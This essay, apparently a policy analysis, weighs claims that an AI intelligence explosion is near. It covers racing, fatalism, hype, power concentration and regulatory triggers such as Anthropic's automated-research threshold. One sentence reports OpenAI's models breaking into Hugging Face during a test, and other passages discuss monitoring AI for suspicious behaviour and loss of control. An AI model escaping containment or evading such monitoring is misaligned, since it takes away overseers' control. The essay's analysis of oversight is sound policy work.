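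But an essay also called *Y2K*, which draws on a lecture by the software engineer Martyn Thomas, notes that the bug did cause quite a lot of critical infrastructure to fail during testing, when engineers could still repair it. Quiggin agrees that the work was important for large organizations whose essential systems relied on correct dates, but he objects to the money spent elsewhere, including on checking whether microwave ovens were ready for the new millennium. The warning was therefore right about a real fault, but much of the spending was unnecessary.

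Quiggin also complains that hardly anyone did serious research on the costs and benefits, before or since. Australia spent $12 billion, and its Senate reviewed the effort in a five-page report. The best reply to the accusation of a false alarm is to keep better records of which faults testers found, what those faults would have done in use, and how less prepared places fared.

This reply only partly works for the singularity. Testers can record each dangerous ability they find and what they do about it, just as the Y2K engineers could list the systems that crashed in their tests. But if a runaway threatened every country at once, there would be no unprepared country to compare with the others, as there was with Italy for Y2K. Y2K also had a date after which everyone could see that the danger had mostly passed. If 2030 passes without a disaster, it could equally be because preparation worked,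 because the alarm was false or because the threshold is further off than predicted. People who say that the threshold is near will probably have this argument for years, even if they are right and governments listen.

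## How can such claims distort preparation?

The case for an early warning depends on people preparing sensibly if they believe it. They might instead rush to build the dangerous machine first, give up, guard against the wrong danger, or give too much power to whoever offers to protect them. The warning may also be partly promotional.

### Racing to be first

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated researchers could produce superintelligence within about a year after that. He argued that whoever had superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage, so he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and protect its laboratories from spies. He expected the government to eventually run the work itself. That November the US-China Economic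 and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI at the top of its annual recommendations.

This reasoning depends on second place being worth very little. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, and being first is worth 100 to either of them. A country that cuts corners while its rival is careful raises its chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent. But each country that cuts corners adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows what one of the countries can expect on average.

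| What the country and its rival do | If second place is worth 0 | If second place is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 90 |
| The country hurries, its rival is careful | 72 | 86 |
| The country is careful, its rival hurries | 18 | 76 |
| Both hurry | 40 | 72 |

If second place is worth nothing, each country does better by hurrying, no matter what the other does, and both end up with 40 when they could have had 50 by being careful. If second place is worth 80, perhaps because the latecomer can soon copy the technology, each does better by being careful. With these numbers, the better choice changes from hurrying to being careful when second place is worth about 69.

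The claim that the singularity is near does the most harm when the speaker adds that the winner takes everything. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". A near date adds to the pressure to win, because it leaves little time to negotiate limits or find ways to check that a rival keeps to them.

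Aschenbrenner answered that a lead gives a country time to be careful. A country can spend six months on safety if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. This is a good argument for protecting a lead, but it also gives the other country a reason to close the gap. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a rival would be more likely to sabotage a Manhattan Project for AI than to wait for it to succeed.

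Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about an AI race in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025). They argue that if a country lets companies use badly tested AI, most of the resulting accidents happen in that country, so its government has its own reason to regulate. They point out that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. However, their analysis leaves out military AI, which was Aschenbrenner's greatest concern.

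Congress did not set up the program that the commission wanted. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. Its purpose is to use AI for scientific research at the Department of Energy, not to reach AGI before China. There is no sign of the Chinese national effort that "AI 2027" predicted. In June 2026 the US government froze the best models of a leading American company, which a government racing to build AGI would be unlikely to do. So far the companies have raced much harder than the governments, though Trump's speech suggests that this could change.

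### Giving up on laws

People can also believe the date is so close that nothing is worth starting. In November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, some AI safety advocates gave up on laws and treaties because they expected recursive self-improvement too soon for either to help. Some estimates put it as early as the summer of 2027. Hashim and colleagues quote the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "maybe something like a one-third chance" of superintelligence within a year if development continued on its current path.

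Even that estimate is a poor reason to give up. It leaves a two-thirds chance that superintelligence will take longer than a year, in which case a law passed next autumn could still matter. It is also based on the assumption that nobody changes the path of development, and the purpose of the law would be to change it.

Hashim concedes that the prospects for federal legislation look grim if there are only a few months left. The White House can act quickly, but he doesn't want to rely on it because it is capricious. He puts more hope in the states, especially California. The journalist Kelsey Piper asks what people who have given up on laws and treaties would do instead. They could only try to persuade AI companies to slow down voluntarily, which she calls "a terrible plan". Her view gained support that month when Amodei rejected the idea that Anthropic should stop training better models even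 if its competitors would not. Some of the company's employees had raised the idea, according to a *New York Times* essay by Jasmine Sun.

Piper also thinks people underestimate how fast Congress can move. Congress did move fast in 2008, when it passed a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and in March 2020, when it passed a $2.2 trillion relief act 16 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. But both laws followed an obvious disaster, and safety advocates want a law before one happens. The forecaster Nate Silver predicted, with medium confidence, that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would very rapidly change what politicians are willing to consider.

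If he is right, it matters a great deal whether a good bill is ready, because legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever text is available. People who stopped drafting in November will not have supplied that text. This fatalism seems to affect few people, but they include some of those who know most about what such a law should contain.

### Guarding against the wrong danger

Officials have limited time, and a danger that sounds enormous can take up more than its share. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, gave the early example of the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies, which applied only to future models more powerful than any then available. The companies therefore largely avoided promising anything about the products they were already selling. Hoes and Gilardi later found that people who read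 extinction warnings do not stop caring about present harms, but officials, unlike those readers, have to choose which dangers to negotiate about.

Later progress has weakened O'Shaughnessy's technical doubts. He thought that models might soon stop improving for lack of data, money or ideas, but AI has since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. His argument about priorities does not depend on those doubts, and Narayanan and Kapoor have developed a version of it that accepts continued rapid progress.

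They divide the route from the laboratory to ordinary life into three stages:

1. **Invention** produces new methods, such as large language models.
2. **Innovation** turns the methods into products that people can use.
3. **Diffusion** spreads the products, while people, firms and laws adapt to them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the last two stages determine how quickly AI changes the economy. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI has met similar obstacles. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor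 had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if invention speeds up without limit.

A government that fears a superintelligence will want to keep powerful AI in few hands, through licenses, export controls and bans on openly released models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, and they think it will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand a shock and recover from it. For example, a request for a persuasive email looks the same to an AI whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Weakening the AI would hurt the honest user too, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve spam filters, browsers and staff training, which also work against scams written by people.

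The two approaches conflict. A few closely guarded laboratories might be easier to control if superintelligence is coming, but they would have more power over everyone else if it is not. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to choosing between the approaches by estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck, but nobody has either kind of basis for this estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not restrict people's freedom based on such a guess, and should choose measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if its assumptions are wrong. Examples are early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government.

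They don't fully follow this rule themselves. For now, they also cautiously recommend promoting open models, while accepting that this might make a superintelligence harder to control, so the measure could do harm if their own assumptions are wrong.

The main rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, argues that the boldest users set the speed of adoption, not the most cautious. While hospitals struggled with official sepsis tools, one study found that 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. More importantly, they argue, an intelligence explosion requires AI laboratories, not hospitals, to use the models, and no regulator or reluctant customer is stopping the laboratories from using their own models for research.

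They compare Narayanan and Kapoor to people who accepted in early March 2020 that COVID-19 cases were growing exponentially but doubted the worst forecasts because the world usually does not change very quickly. They say that being unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and does not show that the technology itself is like earlier ones.

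So far the economic evidence favors Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts their view of the labor market but not of the risks. He is more worried about dangerous abilities that even the developers do not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026). They grant that an attacker does not have to wait for diffusion, but note that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and that these became core tools for defenders even though anyone could download them.

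In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder for them to explain, because OpenAI's models broke into the company during a test, before any customer was involved. Better containment would have stopped them, which fits the view that safety is ordinary engineering. But a policy that covered only deployment would have applied too late to prevent the break-in.

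Narayanan has since moved some way toward his critics. In 2025 he and Kapoor barely discussed recursive self-improvement, because they thought the main obstacles to powerful AI lay outside the AI itself. In a note of September 2026, Narayanan still doubted that an intelligence explosion was close. He expected humans to remain essential even if AI performed every task that people can specify, because the work between tasks is hard to specify. But he wrote that people could lose control of the process if the loop were fully closed, with AI improving AI and no human involved. He thought regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power. Two months later, California and several members of Congress proposed similar rules on AI development.

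Misdirected effort is a real danger, but despite their contrasting titles, the two camps would both support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of these. A claim that the singularity is near does the most damage here if it leads officials to neglect such measures while they argue about a ban.

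### Power for the few

Someone who believes that there is no time for normal government will look for people who can act without it. Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that an intervention is "extraordinary":

- It responds to harm that people expect, not harm that has already happened.
- It restricts people who would not be directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the usual processes of government.

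The freeze on Anthropic's models in June 2026, a few weeks after the paper was written, shows all three signs. It restricted a company because of what its models might make possible, and it took effect without a vote. The paper doesn't rule out such measures, but argues that they need a stronger justification. It describes voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and suggests that such testing could give defenders useful time.

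Governments can keep emergency powers after the emergency has passed. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set sixteen of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. A government that takes control of AI because it expects superintelligence by 2030 may keep that control even if superintelligence doesn't arrive.

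Urgency also favors the firms, because they have most of the experts. One example is the laboratories' own standards body, which critics fear will be lenient. O'Shaughnessy warned in 2023 that treating AI as a matter of national security would move decisions to places like the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little say. He also thought that small companies would find it much harder than large ones to get a license to train advanced models. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan told policymakers to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence", because many proposed defenses against superintelligence concentrate both corporate and government power.

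*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only the people building it can keep everyone else safe. Anyone who accepts this story has no reason to look for other protectors. The people who might offer an alternative may also depend on AI firms. In November 2026 Hendrycks signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which accuses Anthropic of trying to amass power in the name of the greater good. He said that many AI safety groups had privately agreed with it but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding.

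Urgency can also be a reason to spread power more widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued for acting early partly because a small group might seize control of a country. Some emergencies are also real, and a fair process is of little use if it is too slow to prevent the damage.

Of these distortions, this one worries both critics and safety advocates, and it has the clearest examples in 2026. It also does damage if the forecast is wrong, because a government can abandon a race or a mistaken budget more easily than it can give up a power.

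### Selling the future

A company that says it is about to change history may attract investors and staff whether or not it is right. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that a company is close to superintelligence. If it is close, its chief executive will say so 90 percent of the time. If it isn't, he will still say so 80 percent of the time, because the claim is good for business. Hearing him say it should raise your estimate only to 22 percent. If he would say it only 10 percent of the time when the company isn't close, hearing it should raise your estimate to 69 percent.

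Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund named after his essays, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. He may well believe everything he wrote, but the essays also made the fund easier to start.

Morris's VET framework helps explain why frightening claims can also help sell AI. It sorts statements about AI by valence (how good or bad the speaker thinks AI is), effectiveness (how capable it is) and trajectory (how fast it will improve, spread and change society). Morris uses these to describe four common narratives.

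| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | An example Morris gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast | Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky's warnings of extinction |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow | Marcus's newsletter |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor's essay |

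Hype and Doom both describe AI as extremely capable and differ only in whether they present this as good or bad. Morris points out that Doom can therefore also lead people to trust AI too much. Investors can take a warning that a product might end the world as a sign that it is powerful. The MisAnthropic Statement accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, in the same month that METR's assessment spread fear of a catastrophe. This doesn't show that the warnings raised the price, but they didn't deter enough investors to prevent the sale.

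Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, goes further and calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch", which he says lets companies discuss science fiction without explaining how they would build a superintelligence. He was right to ask for an explanation, but recursive self-improvement is more than rhetoric. Two months after Newport wrote, METR estimated that AI was already causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic, though this falls well short of a closed loop.

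A commercial motive is a reason to discount a claim, but not to believe the opposite. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that many well-informed people outside the AI companies also take imminent superintelligence seriously, and that the companies, unlike an ordinary fraud, sell something that works. He is skeptical about the speed and scale of the change, but thinks the skeptics' best arguments don't refute its direction. What a speaker gives up to make a claim also matters. Sinha mentions Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned publicly in September and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation is good evidence that he believed the warning, but not that it is correct.

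VET has its own limit because it sorts claims by their content rather than by the evidence for them. A forecast of fast progress can be both good for business and correct. Morris thinks Normalcy is wrong about the trajectory, and cites the year's results in mathematics and cybersecurity. The commercial motive matters most for claims that nobody can check, such as Altman's claim about a singularity he doesn't define.

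### The claim and the word

The distortions in preparation come from the claim that change is near, so choosing words more carefully would not remove them. If Altman had never mentioned the singularity and had only repeated OpenAI's aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a rival government could still have started to race, and an advocate could still have despaired of passing a law in time. Officials could still have asked for emergency powers or neglected more ordinary problems.

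The word "singularity" does add to two of these problems. Saying that humanity has passed an "event horizon" encourages fatalism in a way that giving a date does not, and the word is too vague for officials to know which danger to prepare for. But only the marketing problem comes mainly from the word, because investors will never be able to check whether 2026 was "the eve of the singularity" the way they can check in April 2028 whether OpenAI has its automated researcher.

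The word "normal" has some of the same faults. Morris fears that it makes people complacent. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* objects to using it for a view that seems to allow for something very like AGI within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor have had to explain that they did not mean "nothing to see here". They say "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they didn't think it would make the contrast with superintelligence clear. Hassabis chose "singularity" for much the same reason.

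## What can governments do when they do not know how near it is?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University, argued that governments can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early 1900s that thought the worst thing about motor cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. Cars would have been easy to regulate then, but the rules would have addressed dust instead of the more serious harms that became clear later.

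In the second International AI Safety Report (February 2026), Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks, and about which safeguards work, arrives slowly. Rules based on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. An intelligence explosion would make the dilemma worse. Society took decades to depend on the car, and for part of that time the harms were visible and the remedies still affordable. In a fast takeoff, that period might last a few months.

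Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For AI, this advice favors rules with expiry dates over either a permanent ban or a promise never to regulate. It also favors caution about irreversible steps, such as publishing a powerful model for anyone to copy.

### How a trigger works

Triggers let legislators decide what to do before they know when they will have to do it. To write one, they have to make four choices:

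1. **What to measure.** The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computing that goes into training a model.
2. **The level.** In the EU, it is 10^25 operations.
3. **Who measures it.** The developer does the sum and has two weeks to notify the European Commission.
4. **What follows.** The law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", so the developer has to test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

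The EU's trigger is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a developer could build an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the computing and stay below the threshold. The speed of AI research is closer to what people fear about a takeoff, but it is much harder to measure.

The right level for a trigger depends on what it sets off. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. With that much uncertainty, a trigger set at 1.5 will sometimes cause a false alarm, and one set at 2.5 may miss a real acceleration. It therefore makes sense to set a low trigger for measures that would do little harm in a false alarm, such as sending in more inspectors, and a high trigger for measures that would do a lot of harm, such as halting an industry.

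### Anthropic's threshold

The best-known trigger tied to the speed of AI research is the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, that 11 others have followed, and that the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Legislators looking for a trigger may well copy Anthropic's.

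There are two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
- The new rate must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
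- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and not to extra staff or chips, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate must therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

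Between August and November 2026, several people judged whether Anthropic had met the second condition.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its public risk report | AI speeds up progress by less than a factor of 2 |
| November 2 | Anthropic, in its amended prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR | It is plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15 |
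| November 6 | Ajeya Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it |
| November 9 | Anthropic, on its new model Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Anthropic, in its second amendment | The company has met it |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the changes in the prospectus. The last two verdicts are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress. Anthropic based the second verdict on what it expects from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

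### What the dispute teaches

Some of the disagreement is about the baseline. Suppose a company's models used to gain an average of 10 points a year on an index, and 13 a year in their best long stretch. If they now gain 22, the pace is more than double the average but less than double the best. METR's baseline included a slow spell, so its factor of 2 may be smaller by the company's stricter test. The baseline will also get harder to estimate once every researcher uses AI, because nobody will be able to observe how fast they would have worked without it.

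The words "or expect" are reasonable because a benchmark score measures research that people finished months ago, so a company that waits for scores will always act late. On November 2 Anthropic added to its prospectus that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until afterward. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic redacted, and that Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

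More openness would help, but it might not settle the matter. Cotra reached a verdict from the public evidence alone, while METR's team saw the private evidence, and METR reports that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Brinsa adds that in the private version of its August report, Anthropic thought its estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. The difference between a factor of 1.97 and one of 2.03 matters little in itself, but a single all-or-nothing threshold makes it decisive and gives a company a reason to land just below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that earlier or more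 easily measured thresholds, with milder consequences, might be sensible.

The biggest weakness is that the company judges itself. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway. A full outside review is compulsory only if a report is significantly redacted and Anthropic has concluded that a model covered in the report crosses the threshold. So unless the trust asks for a review, Anthropic's own conclusion determines whether anyone else has to check it.

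Anthropic has invited more scrutiny than its policy requires, since METR examined the August report before the company had declared the threshold met. The terms of such reviews still favor the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part of their review. Anthropic used neither right, and they expect different terms in future.

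Crossing the threshold also does not by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company plans ambitious security research, and it wants to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or machines. It will also test its models for dangerous tendencies and publish the results. It promises to delay development as needed if it is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Such evidence is hard to imagine while OpenAI is trying to build an automated researcher. Otherwise, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause. When it declared the threshold met, it was still "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no announcement outside the stock market filing.

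A government that wants a trigger of this kind should fix the baseline in advance, have someone outside the company do the measuring, and write down the consequences before anyone reaches the trigger level. It should also make the definition hard to change under pressure. Anthropic clarified its definition in April after readers found the wording unclear. The change was an improvement, but a company can use the same procedure to loosen its own rule.

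### Measures that suit any timeline

Some measures are worth their cost even if no takeoff is coming. Let p be the probability of a takeoff soon, B₁ the benefit of a measure if it comes, B₀ the benefit if it doesn't, and C the cost. The measure pays if

p × B₁ + (1 − p) × B₀ > C

If a measure's benefit without a takeoff (B₀) is greater than its cost (C), and the measure is at least as useful in a takeoff, it is worth funding whatever the probability of a takeoff (p). For example, if a country spends $10 billion on protecting hospitals and power stations from hackers, and this prevents $15 billion of damage by ordinary criminals, its officials can approve the money without agreeing about the singularity.

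Encryption shows how a defense prepared for one danger can help against another. In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked cryptographers for methods that would withstand quantum computers, although nobody could say when a powerful one would exist. It published the first standards in August 2024. When AI found weaknesses in existing cryptography in December 2026, technology companies could switch to newer encryption sooner than planned because the replacement was ready. Likewise, defenses against biological weapons, such as testing sewage for new viruses and preparing to make vaccines quickly, would help against a natural epidemic or a laboratory accident as well as an attack planned with AI.

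Outside measurement of AI research is cheap by comparison, and governments could use it to find out whether they need anything more expensive. *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an AP report in Deccan Chronicle, points out that most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks has come from the companies. According to the three specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, evaluators see only what a company chooses to show them, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. A law could instead give evaluators a standing right to the kinds of data METR used, from every leading company. The same data would also show if progress were slowing down, which could save a government from an expensive mistake.

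The same specialists warn that there is no settled science of testing frontier AI. They say that models reach the top of the scale on old benchmarks, results come without margins of error, and a certificate soon goes out of date as the system changes. Regular measurements by the same method would partly solve this, because a trend can be informative even if each figure is rough. Regulators would also have to settle what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, a question Lorica raises. An engineer using AI to fix a bug probably doesn't count, but a system that designs and runs its own experiments might.

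Incident reporting helps because people can learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster. California already requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Aviation goes further and collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody. NASA has run a confidential system for these reports since 1976, and pilots who report an unintended violation within ten days usually escape a penalty. An AI laboratory has more reason than a pilot to hide a near miss, because it may lose customers, so governments might need to promise similar leniency to get honest reports.

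These measures all require people in government who understand the technology. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes people who can run scientifically valid tests of frontier models as the scarcest resource, and most of them now work for private companies. Hiring them takes time, so a government has to start before a trigger fires. If the alarm proves false, they can still evaluate the software that hospitals and tax offices buy. I would put staff first among these measures, because without them a government has to take the companies' word for everything else.

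### Limits on research computing power

Other measures make sense only if the threshold is near. The most discussed is a limit on the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI research, which Hashim and colleagues thought a state could adopt early in 2027. The leading companies have called for broadly similar measures. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, and Stanciuc reports that Altman asked in December for common limits on how fast AI improves itself. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

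Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips for research and a new law allows only 30 percent. The company has to use the rest for something else, such as serving customers. But if its total stock of chips doubles every year, its research computing returns to the old level within a year and then keeps growing. The limit delays that growth by about a year. The permitted share would have to halve every year to hold research computing steady.

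The growth model from earlier gives a similar result for a runaway. If the total stock of chips is fixed, a limit that halves the share used for research also halves the number of AI researchers. With a λ of 0.8, progress then runs at 57 percent of its former speed, and a runaway that would have taken five years takes almost nine. The limit delays the runaway but does not stop it, because whether one happens depends on λ and β, not on the number of chips. How much the delay helps depends on what people do with the extra time.

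The real delay would probably be shorter, because a company would give up its least useful experiments first. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of its research computing in one week of July, and safety work about 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At those shares, a company could halve its research computing without cutting either kind of work.

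Those figures show that a company can estimate where its computing goes, but a regulator would have to audit the categories. If the law exempted safety work, companies would have a reason to relabel other research as safety. Some work belongs in both categories, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful. A company could also learn from the work its models do for customers, which would count as service rather than research.

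Competition is a more serious objection. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. A law that binds every American company, but not Chinese ones, answers only part of this objection. Companies might also keep buying chips while the limit lasts, so research would jump ahead when it ended.

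If no takeoff is coming, the limit delays useful models needlessly, although the chips it frees would let more people use existing models. B₀ in the formula above is then negative, so the case for the limit depends entirely on p and B₁. The limit is therefore a good candidate for a rule that takes effect only when a trigger is met, rather than from the first day.

### Where the two camps can agree

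People who expect a takeoff and people who see AI as a normal technology can both support measures that make sense on any timeline. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several, none of which requires the kind of guess about catastrophe that they object to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems, and someone who considers AI safety ordinary engineering could agree.

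A trigger might extend the agreement to some stronger measures by making a law apply only if AI research runs away. A skeptic who is sure this will not happen should expect the law to impose almost no burden, while someone who expects a runaway should expect it to take effect in time. Both can therefore vote for it without settling who is right.

A law that takes effect at a set trigger works only if both skeptics and people who expect a takeoff trust the trigger, and they want it to measure different things. People who expect a takeoff would treat a doubling in the speed of AI research as the warning, because they think waiting for harm outside the laboratory would be too late. Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider faster invention dangerous in itself. Narayanan has accepted regulation of a fully closed loop, in which AI research runs without people, but Anthropic declared its threshold met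 based on a forecast, while people were still running its research. A law with Anthropic's threshold as its trigger would already have taken effect, and a skeptic would call it a false alarm.

They are also unlikely to agree on openly released models. People who fear a takeoff want to restrict these models, while Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favor them. A government cannot fully resolve this disagreement by setting a trigger and waiting to see who is right, because it cannot recall a model that people around the world have already copied.
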